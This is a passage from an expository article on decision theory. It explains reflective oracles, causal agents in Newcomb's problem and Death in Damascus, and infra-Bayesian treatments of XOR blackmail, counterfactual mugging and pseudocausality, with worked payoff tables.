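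Kosoy answered that one can't assume both that the agent is much more powerful than the predictor and that the predictor is likely to be right from the start, because the agent could simulate the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. She also asked how the agent would know that the predictor was reliable. It would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many such predictors, and it would then also learn that one-boxing leads to full boxes. Demski replied that an agent that can diagonalise in this way may have no reason to, and the predictor would then have no reason to expect it to do so.

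Demski is right that being able to defeat a predictor doesn't make it unreliable, just as being able to break a promise doesn't make someone a liar. But Kosoy's point limits what the problem can stipulate. A weaker predictor's accuracy depends on how the agent uses its extra power, so the problem can't guarantee that accuracy for every agent, whereas it can with one-way access to an oracle.

Their proposed solutions are similar. Demski suggested that the agent spend part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind, where it could discover that deciding early and visibly gets better results. Kosoy described a repeated game in which the predictor sees the agent's state at the start of each round and simulates it. The simulation succeeds if the agent doesn't run any program too computationally demanding for the predictor to simulate. Otherwise, the predictor may leave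 the box empty by default. The agent can learn that it gets the million whenever it avoids such programs and one-boxes, and it settles on this policy if it has no way to exploit the predictor for more.

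## Reflective oracles

If an agent asks a truthful oracle what it will do and then does the opposite, the oracle has no correct answer. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this problem with an oracle that answers questions about probabilities and may answer at random in borderline cases. The agent and the predictor can then both query the same oracle, even about each other.

### What the oracle has to get right

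The machines in this model are Turing machines that can toss coins and call an oracle. A query consists of a machine M, which outputs 0 or 1 and stops with probability 1, and a threshold p between 0 and 1. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself call the oracle, even about M. A *reflective oracle* obeys three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle returns 1.
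- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle returns 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer, or pick one at random with any odds.

If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle must return 1 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0 at a threshold of 0.8. It may return either answer only at a threshold of exactly 0.7. Another machine can find this probability to any precision by trying different thresholds. Calls are independent, so if the oracle answers a query at random, repeating the query may produce a different answer.

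### The liar machine

The *liar machine* queries the oracle about itself with a threshold of one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1. The machine then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, which leaves three cases:

- If 1 − x is greater than one half, the oracle must return 1, so x = 1. But then 1 − x is 0.
- If 1 − x is less than one half, the oracle must return 0, so x = 0. But then 1 − x is 1.
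- If 1 − x is exactly one half, then x is one half too, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent, so the oracle has to toss a fair coin. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that this holds for every reflective oracle.

The third rule allows any odds when the probability equals the threshold, but here only one choice of odds makes them equal. If the liar machine uses a threshold of 0.9 instead, the oracle must return 1 exactly 10% of the time. The machine still can't make the oracle inconsistent by asking twice. If it uses a threshold of one half and outputs 1 only when both answers are 0, then (1 − x)² must equal one half, so x, the probability that the oracle returns 1, is about 29%.

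If the Being asks the oracle whether the agent is more likely to one-box than not, and fills box 2 when the answer is 1, the contrary agent in front of transparent boxes becomes a liar machine. The oracle then has to answer 0 or 1 with equal probability, and every prediction is wrong, as with the randomising Being earlier.

### Why such an oracle exists

A reflective oracle's answers to all queries must be consistent with one another. An oracle can be described by a table that lists, for each query, the probability that it returns 1. Any such table determines the probability that each machine would output 1 if it got its answers from the table. You can then correct the table by entering 1 for each query where the machine's probability is above the query's threshold, 0 where it is below, and any number from 0 to 1 where they are equal. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this correction,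 meaning a table that the correction can leave unchanged.

The liar machine shows why a fixed point exists. On a graph of the corrected entry against the old entry x, the corrected entry is 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 when x is above it. A fixed point is where the graph meets the diagonal, because the old and corrected entries are equal there. Any corrected entry is allowed at x = 1/2, so the graph has a vertical line there, which crosses the diagonal at a height of 1/2. Without that line, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and miss the diagonal.

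Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general result with an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem requires the set of allowed corrections to be convex, which it is because the oracle can randomise at equality.

For finitely many queries, they also give a more elementary proof that uses Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Each query has a player, who answers 0 or 1. Answering 0 gives a utility of p, and answering 1 gives a utility equal to the probability that M outputs 1. The player therefore prefers the correct answer, and is indifferent when that probability equals p.

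The game needs extra players because a machine may query itself. Suppose the liar machine read its answer directly from its own player. If the player chose 1, the machine would output 0 and the player's payoff would be zero, so the player would choose 0 for a payoff of one half. The machine would then always output 1, making 0 the wrong answer. To prevent this, the machine gets its answers from copies of the player, and each copy plays a variant of Matching Pennies against an auxiliary player that forces it to choose with the same probabilities as the original. If there are n queries and no machine makes more than B calls, the game has n(2B + 1) players, which is three for the liar machine.

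This construction works if the machines only make queries in the finite set. Any method for finding Nash equilibria will then find suitable answers for the oracle.

### A causal agent in front of the boxes

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory. The world is a program W that contains the agent's program A. To evaluate an action, the agent considers a version of the world in which that action replaces its actual one and everything else stays the same. It can't just run these versions, because other agents in the world might be simulating it in turn.

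Instead, the agent describes a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2,

where u₁ and u₀ are the expected utilities of actions 1 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle about E with a threshold of one half and takes the action that the oracle returns. It makes only one call, so it always finishes.

For Newcomb's problem, W can have the same form as Slepnev's world program, which calls A once for the prediction and again for the act. A returns 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing. A can now randomise, so the two calls may return different results.

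The causal agent replaces the second call with the action it is considering. It leaves the first call unchanged, because the action cannot influence a prediction the Being has already made. If A returns 1 with probability q, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Dividing by $1,001,000 scales the payoffs to between 0 and 1, so u₁ − u₀ is −1/1001. E outputs 1 with probability 500/1001, or about 0.4995.

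This is below one half for any q, so every reflective oracle must return 0, and the agent two-boxes. The first call also returns 0, so box 2 is empty and the agent receives $1,000. The prediction was correct, and the agent could have used the oracle to learn in advance that the box would be empty. A consistent predictor therefore does not by itself favour one-boxing. In the same world, a program that always returns 1 receives $1,000,000.

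An agent can also use the oracle to reach the opposite decision, by replacing *both* calls with the action it is considering. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so E outputs 1 with probability 1000/1001. The oracle returns 1, and the agent one-boxes. This agent differs from the causal one only in which parts of the world it holds fixed.

The agent's choice also depends on how the world program W is written. If W called A only once and used the result as both the prediction and the act, replacing that call would change both, and even the causal agent would one-box. But this version uses the earlier trick of leaving box 2 undecided until the agent has chosen.

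### Death in Damascus with separate calls

For Death in Damascus, W calls A once to decide where Death goes and again to decide where you go. An output of 1 means staying in Damascus, and A returns 1 with probability d. Survival is worth 1 and death is worth 0.

The causal agent holds Death's location fixed, so staying is worth 1 − d and fleeing is worth d. E therefore outputs 1 with probability

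((1 − d) − d + 1) / 2 = 1 − d.

But d is also the probability that the oracle returns 1 when the agent queries it about E. E therefore behaves exactly like the liar machine, so d must be one half. The agent survives half the time, which is the best any policy can do against a Death who knows only the probabilities of the agent's choices.

The causal agent does as well as possible in Death in Damascus but badly in Newcomb's problem, because swapping the prediction and the act changes the payoff only in Newcomb's problem. You survive if Death expects you in Damascus and you flee to Aleppo, and also if Death expects you in Aleppo and you stay in Damascus. The prediction and the act affect the payoff in the same way, so an agent that adjusts only its act can still settle on the best policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that two-boxes after a prediction of one-boxing gets $1,001,000, but one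 that one-boxes after a prediction of two-boxing gets nothing.

Because the two calls are independent, the reflective oracle supplies Death with a probability prediction, not an action prediction.

The independence keeps players from predicting each other's random choices. If repeating a query always produced the same answer, the player in Matching Pennies who wants the coins to differ could repeat the opponent's query, see which side the opponent was about to choose, and pick the opposite side. That player would win every round, and the opponent's way of choosing would no longer be optimal.

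### What a computer can work out

Leike and colleagues show that a reflective oracle can be *limit computable*. An ordinary program can then keep revising its estimates of the oracle's answers so that each estimate approaches the correct value, though the program can never determine how close an estimate is.

Their program lists all possible queries. At stage k, it assigns a probability to each of the first k queries, using only multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and checks these probabilities by running the machines for k steps. It then looks for a more precise assignment that covers one more query and passes the check. If there is none, it goes back and tries a different assignment. Each stage has only finitely many assignments, and the existence of a reflective oracle guarantees that some sequence of assignments can be continued through every stage. The program therefore eventually stops revising its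 choice at any given stage.

No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could calculate, to within one third, the probability that the oracle returns 1 on any query. You could then build a machine T that runs this program on the query asking whether T itself outputs 1 with probability above one half. T outputs 0 if the result is above one half, and 1 otherwise. T doesn't toss coins or call the oracle, so its output is certain, and the oracle must return that same output with certainty. The calculation is precise enough to determine the oracle's answer, but T then outputs the opposite, which is a contradiction.

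The liar machine gets only a random answer from the oracle, whereas T gets the probability of each answer. Agents that can only query the oracle therefore cannot diagonalise against a predictor based on a reflective oracle, but an agent that could calculate the oracle's probabilities exactly would be able to.

Reflective oracles are also not halting oracles. Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine is guaranteed to solve the halting problem when given an arbitrary reflective oracle, because the oracle's random answers hide too much information.

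### Learning about other agents

So far the agent has known the program that runs its world. An agent that doesn't know the program can assign prior probabilities to a range of hypotheses and learn from experience. To learn to predict another agent reliably, it must give that agent's policy a nonzero prior probability. Game theorists call this condition a *grain of truth*. The condition is hard to meet because an agent that plans against every policy in a collection usually ends up with a policy outside that collection.

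Reflective oracles solve this problem. If a machine with access to the oracle can generate a world, another machine with the same access can act optimally in it. Agents that plan with the oracle can therefore include one another among their hypotheses.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that if such agents know the rules of a repeated game, they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. This can fail if they don't know the rules. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents repeatedly play Matching Pennies. The first wants the coins to match and keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could do better, but neither tries because each believes that if it departs from its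 routine, it will probably never earn anything again.

The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the agent try actions it would otherwise avoid. Wyeth and colleagues show that agents using this method approach a Nash equilibrium even if they don't initially know there are other players. Their strategies can also be limit computable.

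These results do not cover Newcomb's problem, where the Being's prediction depends on the policy of the agent that is choosing. In the games that Wyeth and colleagues consider, a player's environment depends on the other players' policies but not on the player's own.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) studies agents that predict a whole universe, including their own future actions. Such an agent may be unsure what its own program will do, so its choice can be evidence about similar agents. It follows evidential decision theory and cooperates with an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

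The same reasoning can lead to one-boxing. Suppose the agent thinks its program is equally likely to one-box 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and the Being predicts the agent's choice with a separate call to that program. If the agent one-boxes, its program is probably the first kind, and the chance that box 2 is full is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If it two-boxes, the chance is 18%. The expected payoff is then $820,000 for one-boxing and $181,000 for two-boxing.

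If the agent is certain that its program one-boxes half the time, its choice gives it no new information about the program, and the Being's call is independent of the agent's. The chance of a full box is 50% either way, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. In this model, evidential reasoning favours one-boxing only if the agent is sufficiently uncertain about how often its program one-boxes.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents have a general reason to expect such correlations. An agent that gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions favours universes that contain similar agents, because the same part of the description can cover all of them.

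They also propose a different oracle, which answers questions about a single universal predictor instead of arbitrary machines. With a reflective oracle, a machine that never stops can still contribute arbitrary predictions. The new oracle excludes these predictions, but it requires all agents to share the same prior and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) considers prediction without planning. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that combines the forecasts of all programs, giving shorter ones more weight. Normally, its hypotheses cannot use its forecasts, which are too hard for them to compute. With a reflective oracle, the predictor's hypotheses include every hypothesis that can be computed from its own forecasts. Kusum also shows that there is a universal predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute all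 of its hypotheses.

Reflective Solomonoff induction helps with an agent that is contrary only some of the time. Suppose the agent faces the boxes every day. On odd days it does whatever the predictor considers less likely, and on even days it repeats the previous day's choice. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn a rule like the even-day one when the odd-day choices react to its forecasts. The reflective version always learns the rule, and its even-day forecasts approach certainty, though the agent can still defeat it on odd days.

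The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on even days and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd days. Because the predictor considers this hypothesis, the hypothesis can outperform it by only a limited amount over time. Their odd-day forecasts are the same, so the limit applies to the predictor's even-day errors.

### Many oracles, many outcomes

The choice of reflective oracle doesn't affect the causal agent's result in Newcomb's problem or Death in Damascus, but it does in other problems.

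Suppose a rescuer, instead of Death, goes to the city where she expects to find you. Being rescued is worth 10 in Damascus and 1 in Aleppo, and missing her is worth 0. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability d, there are three consistent possibilities:

| Probability of staying, d | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1/11 | about 0.91 |

If the oracle sends the agent to Aleppo, the rescuer goes there too. The agent correctly calculates that it would miss her if it went to Damascus, so it goes to Aleppo and gets a payoff of 1. With a different oracle, the same agent would get 10 in the same world.

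With transparent boxes, there is a similar choice of oracle answers if the agent one-boxes only when it sees a full box. The oracle can always return 1, always return 0, or toss a fair coin. Earlier, the Being's preferences could decide between consistent predictions, but an oracle has no preferences that an agent could reason about.

The same thing happens in games. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that their causal agents play a Nash equilibrium with any reflective oracle, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. They present this as a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world. One can object that it doesn't explain why the players reach one equilibrium rather than another, since the choice of oracle settles this in advance.

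Wyeth and colleagues say that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point", and they find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share the same oracle. They consider it more reasonable for a single agent predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture. Sharing matters for the rescuer because if her oracle returned Damascus and yours returned Aleppo, she would miss you even though both oracles were reflective.

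The choice of oracle can also bring in outside information. The rules don't constrain its answers about machines that never stop, so those answers could encode any sequence. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with the help of some reflective oracle. A particular oracle could therefore contain the solution to the halting problem, even though no single method extracts it from every oracle. The search procedure of Leike and colleagues selects one oracle, but which one depends on the order of the queries and on arbitrary choices during the search. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether their alternative is unique for a given prior.

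In the rescuer's case, the agent can avoid the problem by replacing both calls with the action it is considering. It then compares 10 for Damascus with 1 for Aleppo, and it goes to Damascus under every reflective oracle. This works because both calls are to the agent's own program. When two different agents have to meet, each can replace only the calls to itself, and the outcome again depends on the oracle.

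## Treating a wrong prediction as impossible

A predictor with an oracle is right because the oracle gives it true answers. Infra-Bayesianism, an approach to learning in which an agent works with sets of probability distributions, can represent a perfect predictor without an oracle. The environment contains a guess about the agent's entire policy, and nothing connects this guess to the agent's actual policy. When the agent evaluates its options, it gives a wrong guess no weight, provided it is likely enough to prove the guess wrong.

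### Sets of distributions and the worst case

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy explained why an agent that faces a predictor needs sets. An agent can only use hypotheses that take less computation than the agent itself. If something in the environment can predict the agent, the agent can't predict it, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes the whole environment.

The agent may still know part of the truth. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the agent knows only that every second bit is 0. A single probability distribution would also have to give odds for the other bits. The agent can avoid this by using the set of *all* distributions in which every second bit is certain to be 0.

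A set of probability distributions doesn't give a single expected payoff for each option, so an infra-Bayesian agent judges each option by its lowest expected payoff. Suppose a bent coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.45. A ticket that pays $10 on heads is worth at least $3 on average, and one that pays $10 on tails is worth at least $5.50, so the agent takes the tails ticket.

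The worst-case probability is 0.3 for the heads ticket and 0.45 for the tails ticket. The agent's choice of ticket can't influence the coin, but it changes which probability the agent uses. Similarly, an agent's choice of policy can change which prediction counts, even though the prediction is already fixed.

### Missing probability

The construction measures losses instead of gains, from 0 for the best result to 1 for the worst. The agent wants the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss.

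The probabilities here may add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability of a contradiction, which occurs when the agent does something that the guess rules out. A contradiction adds nothing to the expected loss. For example, if there is a 50% chance of a loss of 0.4, a 30% chance of a loss of 1, and 20% is missing, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The agent doesn't rescale the remaining 80%, so a contradiction counts as a loss of 0, the best possible result.

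Formally, a *contribution* gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers sum to at most 1. The agent works with a closed, convex set of contributions that also contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. Including mixtures and smaller contributions simplifies the mathematics and never raises the worst-case loss.

### A guess in a hidden state

Any Newcombian problem, which specifies the chances of each next observation given the policy and the observations so far, can supply the rules for such an environment:

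1. The hidden state contains a guess g, which is a complete deterministic policy. Every guess is possible, and none has a probability.
2. If the agent takes the action that g gives, the environment produces the next observation with the probabilities that the problem specifies for an agent with policy g.
3. If the agent takes any other action, that branch ends and its probability goes missing.
4. When the episode ends, the next one begins with a new guess, which may be different.

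The environment never queries the agent's policy. It responds to the agent's actions and to its own hidden state.

To evaluate a policy π against a guess g, the agent adds up P(h | g) × L(h) over every outcome h in which π would take the same actions as g. P(h | g) is the probability of h for an agent with policy g, and L(h) is its loss. The model's loss for π is the largest of these sums over all guesses. When g is π, the sum includes every outcome and equals π's true expected loss. Since the model takes the largest sum, it can overestimate a policy's loss but never underestimate it.

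In Newcomb's problem with closed boxes, let leaving with $1,000,000 be a loss of 0 and leaving with $1,000 a loss of 1.

| Policy | Guess: one-box | Guess: two-box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| Two-box | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |

The agent one-boxes. The dominance argument for two-boxing no longer works, because the two cells where the prediction is wrong now count as contradictions instead of payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0. One-boxing is now at least as good as two-boxing under either guess.

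### The Nirvana trick

This idea comes from *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), which Kosoy wrote with Alex Appel (Diffractor). They use rewards instead of losses and imagine an opponent, Murphy, who picks the worst case. They write each possible policy into its own environment. If you depart from the policy in your environment, you go to "Nirvana", where the reward is very high or infinite. Murphy wants you to do badly, so he picks an environment whose policy matches yours.

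Kosoy and Appel considered two sizes for this reward. The first is the highest ordinary reward, 1 per round, forever. It makes the mathematics cleaner, but it can fail to deter Murphy from a wrong guess if you are unlikely to expose the guess or would expose it only in the distant future. The second is an infinite reward, which deters Murphy whenever you have any chance of exposing the guess.

The infinite reward works only if policies are deterministic. An agent that chose by tossing a coin would make either prediction wrong half the time, so its expected reward would be infinite whatever Murphy did. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat a random choice as a deterministic decision to use a random number generator in the environment. The model then has to specify whether the predictor can read the generator.

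Missing probability has the same effect as the finite reward but needs no imaginary state, because it counts as a loss of 0, the best ordinary result. A coauthor later wrote that the trick, once a "weird hack that happens to work", now "pops straight out" of the mathematics.

The trick gives the impossible cells of the payoff table a value that makes the agent ignore them. For a single game with a known table, crossing those cells out would work just as well, so one could object that the trick assumes the answer. The trick is more useful for an agent that learns, because it turns "I am facing a perfect predictor" into a hypothesis that the agent can consider alongside others. If the agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly and can learn this hypothesis, it has to settle on one-boxing to do nearly as well as an agent that knew the rules from the start.

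A program that already knows the rules can leave out the predictor's guess. In the experiment with an imperfect predictor, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* lets the set of distributions depend directly on the agent's policy.

According to a comment on Kosoy and Appel's introduction, the trick also works for an agent that assumes the *best* case, but wrong guesses must then lead to hell instead of Nirvana. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020), a later part of the same sequence, gives a reason to prefer assuming the worst case. If the true environment has a property that the agent can learn, an agent that assumes the worst case will eventually do at least as well as that property allows it to guarantee, which is not assured for an agent that assumes the best case.

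### XOR blackmail

In Newcomb's problem, a wrong guess leads to a certain contradiction. In *XOR blackmail*, it may lead to one only some of the time. Your house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost you $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether you have termites and can predict you perfectly. The blackmailer writes a letter saying that exactly one of the following is true, and sends it only if the letter is truthful:

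- You have no termites, and you will pay the blackmailer $1,000.
- You have termites, and you will not pay.

("XOR" is the logical operation "one or the other but not both".)

If your policy is to pay, you get the letter whenever you have no termites. You lose $1,000 with probability 99% and $1,000,000 with probability 1%, or $10,990 on average. If your policy is to refuse, you get the letter only when you have termites. You lose $1,000,000 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, or $10,000 on average. Refusing is better because neither policy affects the termites.

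Evidential decision theory nevertheless recommends paying once the letter arrives, because paying is then conclusive evidence that you have no termites and refusing is conclusive evidence that you do. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, since paying can't remove termites. If theories are judged by whether they recommend the best policy, causal decision theory gets this problem right and evidential decision theory gets Newcomb's problem right.

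For the infra-Bayesian model, let a loss of $1,000,000 count as 1, so that $1,000 counts as 0.001.

| Policy | Guess: pay | Guess: refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose you pay but the guess is that you refuse. The blackmailer then sends the letter only if there are termites. With probability 99% there is no letter and no loss. With probability 1% the letter comes and you pay, which contradicts the guess, so the calculation treats this case as impossible and leaves out the million-dollar loss.

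If you refuse but the guess is that you pay, the letter comes with probability 99%. Refusing then contradicts the guess, so the model treats this case as impossible and drops its 99% probability. In the remaining 1%, you have termites and get no letter, which leaves a loss of 0.01. This is no worse than your loss under the correct guess, so the model recommends refusing.

### Counterfactual mugging

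In *counterfactual mugging*, both evidential and causal decision theory recommend the worse policy. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000 only if you would have paid on heads. A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average, and refusing gains nothing.

Once the coin has landed heads, you can only lose by paying. Kosoy told Filan that agents following the classical theories would commit in advance to paying if they could, but cannot do so on their own.

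On a scale where receiving $10,000 is a loss of 0 and paying $100 is a loss of 1, ending up with nothing is a loss of about 0.990. In the infra-Bayesian model, the worst-case loss is 0.5 for paying and about 0.990 for refusing, so paying is the better choice.

It still recommends paying after the coin has landed heads, because of the way an infra-Bayesian agent updates. An ordinary Bayesian agent drops the tails branch and rescales what is left. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps, for each guess, the expected loss from the branch that did not happen. If the guess is that you pay, the tails branch contributes nothing. If the guess is that you refuse, it contributes half of 0.990, or 0.495. The agent then compares its two actions:

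| After heads | Guess: pay | Guess: refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.495 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

These are the same worst cases as before the toss. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that this holds in general. If the agent prefers one continuation to another after an observation, it would also have preferred that continuation beforehand.

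### A guess that the agent can't contradict

The model fails when box 2 is transparent and the Being fills it if and only if you would one-box if you saw it full. Getting $1,000,000 counts as a loss of 0, $1,000 as 0.999, and $0 as 1.

| Policy | True loss | Model's loss | Worst guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 0 | 1 | one-box only if empty |
| One-box only if full | 0 | 0.999 | always two-box |
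| Always two-box | 0.999 | 0.999 | always two-box |
| One-box only if empty | 1 | 1 | one-box only if empty |

Suppose you one-box only if the box is full, and the guess is that you always two-box. The guess is wrong about what you would do with a full box, but the environment acts on it and leaves the box empty. You see an empty box and take both, which matches the guess. You could prove the guess wrong only in front of a full box, which the guess prevents you from ever seeing.

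In the model, the agent expects an empty box whatever its policy, so the best loss it can expect is 0.999, although the true optimum is 0. The model also gives the same score to a policy that earns $1,000,000 and one that earns $1,000, so an agent that relies on the model could choose either.

Under the empty-box query, by contrast, the model yields the best policy, which is to one-box only if the box is empty. If the guess is that you would two-box on seeing an empty box, the environment shows you an empty box, and you contradict the guess by one-boxing.

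*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* distinguishes the two cases by the kind of sacrifice each involves. Under the empty-box query, you are willing to make a bad situation worse, by leaving $1,000 behind, so that it never occurs. A wrong guess puts you in that situation, where you can refute the guess. Under the full-box query, you are willing to make a good situation worse, by giving up the extra $1,000, so that it can occur, but a wrong guess keeps you out of that situation, so you can't refute the guess there.

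### Pseudocausality

*Pseudocausality* is a condition that rules out this kind of failure when the agent plays many times. Call an outcome compatible with a policy if every action in it is the one the policy gives for the observations up to that point. The observations themselves can be anything. A problem satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π* with the following property:

> If every outcome that has positive probability under a policy π is compatible with π*, then π is also optimal.

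In other words, no suboptimal policy can pass for π* by differing from it only where the suboptimal policy never arrives.

The full-box query has two optimal policies that never randomise, and neither has this property:

- **Always one-box.** An agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty always finds it empty, one-boxes, and gets $0. An agent that always one-boxes would have done the same with an empty box, so the outcome is compatible with its policy, but the first agent's policy is not optimal.
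- **One-box only if full.** An agent that always two-boxes finds an empty box, takes both, and gets $1,000. This is also what an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full would have done with an empty box, but always two-boxing is not optimal.

XOR blackmail does satisfy the condition. The optimal policy is to refuse, and an agent that pays will do so 99% of the time, which is incompatible with refusing. Counterfactual mugging and Newcomb's problem with closed boxes also satisfy it.

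*Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022), an introduction for readers who want to avoid most of the mathematics, explains pseudocausality more loosely, as the condition that the environment must not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. This condition excludes the problem with the empty-box query, where an agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty gets a full box because of what it would do with an empty one, which it never sees. That problem still satisfies pseudocausality, because all the suboptimal policies lead to actions that this agent would not take.

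### When the model finds the right policy

A theorem connects pseudocausality to learning. Suppose an agent plays the same problem in endlessly many episodes, each of a fixed length, and gives episode k a weight proportional to γᵏ, where γ is below 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more the agent cares about later episodes. If the problem satisfies pseudocausality, then as γ approaches 1:

- the lowest loss achievable in the model approaches the true lowest loss, and
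- policies that come ever closer to the optimum in the model also come ever closer to the true optimum.

To prove this, suppose that the agent follows π* in every episode, and call a guess *harmful* if it makes the agent's loss in an episode higher than the true optimum. The agent must have some chance of contradicting a harmful guess. Otherwise, every outcome possible under that guess would be compatible with π*, and by pseudocausality the guessed policy would be optimal too. The agent's loss would then equal the true optimum, so the guess would not be harmful.

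A single episode has finitely many possible guesses, so there is a number s below 1 such that, in any episode with a harmful guess, the agent avoids contradicting the guess with probability at most s. After m such episodes, at most sᵐ of the probability is left, and the total loss is at most sᵐ. This bound is close to zero when m is large, and when m is small, the harmful episodes have little weight if γ is close to 1. So harmful guesses can't keep the loss far above the true optimum.

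The theorem applies to problems that restart each episode. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* also covers problems that never restart, but requires that changing what the policy does in the distant future has little effect now. A Being that fills the box if you will one-box on the next 100 rounds meets this requirement, but one that fills it only if you will one-box forever does not, because two-boxing once a million rounds from now would leave the box empty today.

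### A predictor that sometimes makes mistakes

A slightly unreliable predictor might give you a chance to prove it wrong, even if a perfect one never does. Suppose the Being uses the full-box query, but mistakenly fills the box with probability ε if you would two-box on seeing it full. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full can now contradict the guess that it always two-boxes, because with probability ε it sees a full box and takes only that box.

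The payoff of $1,001,000 is now possible, so we assign it a loss of 0 and assign $0 a loss of 1. On this scale, $1,000,000 is a loss of about 0.001 and $1,000 is a loss of about 0.999. In a single episode, the guess "always two-box" gives this agent a loss of (1 − ε) × 0.999. An agent that actually always two-boxes has the same loss, so one episode isn't enough to distinguish the two policies.

Suppose the guess is "always two-box" in each of n episodes. The agent that one-boxes only if the box is full has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ of never contradicting this guess. A contradiction in any episode removes the whole branch, including losses from earlier episodes, so this agent's average loss per episode is 0.999 × (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The agent that always two-boxes never contradicts the guess, so its average loss stays at 0.999 × (1 − ε).

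The worst case may also include some correct guesses, since these use up none of the remaining probability. With ε = 1%, the average losses per episode are:

| Episodes | One-box only if full, wrong guess every time | One-box only if full, worst sequence of guesses | Always two-box, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
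| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

One-boxing on a full box is already better after two episodes, but the model's loss takes much longer to approach the true value of about 0.001. Over 1,000 episodes, the worst sequence contains about 99 wrong guesses. By 100,000 episodes, even one wrong guess would lower the agent's expected loss, so the worst sequence contains only correct guesses.

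*Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* points out that if contradictions earn infinite reward, Murphy has to guess correctly even in a single episode, because any chance of Nirvana, however small, makes the agent's expected reward infinite.

The noise can also come from the agent's actions. In a version from *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a coin occasionally makes the agent do the opposite of what it intends. The Being sees the coin and responds to the reversed action. If the Being wrongly guesses that the agent intends to two-box when it sees a full box, and the coin reverses the action, the Being expects one-boxing and fills the box. The agent then intends to one-box, which contradicts the guess, so the agent goes to Nirvana even though the coin makes it reach for both boxes.

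The same work also handles a perfect predictor without noise. It lets an outcome be *possible* with a probability smaller than any positive number, and Murphy avoids any guess that leaves even this much chance of Nirvana. This gives the right answer for the full-box query, but the agent must distinguish impossible events from possible ones whose probability is effectively zero, which no finite amount of experience could teach it to do.

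Another response is to accept the failure and treat pseudocausality as a test of whether a problem is fair. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* observes that one can always invent a problem that rewards everyone except the followers of a particular decision theory, and that failing such a problem doesn't count against the theory. Also, a learning agent should abandon a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, so one can't expect it to keep following the policy the hypothesis recommended for that situation.

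The argument from learning explains why the full-box query is hard to learn, but it doesn't show that the problem is unfair. The Being asks only what you would do if you saw the million, and it rewards anyone who would leave the $1,000, whatever decision theory they follow.

### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

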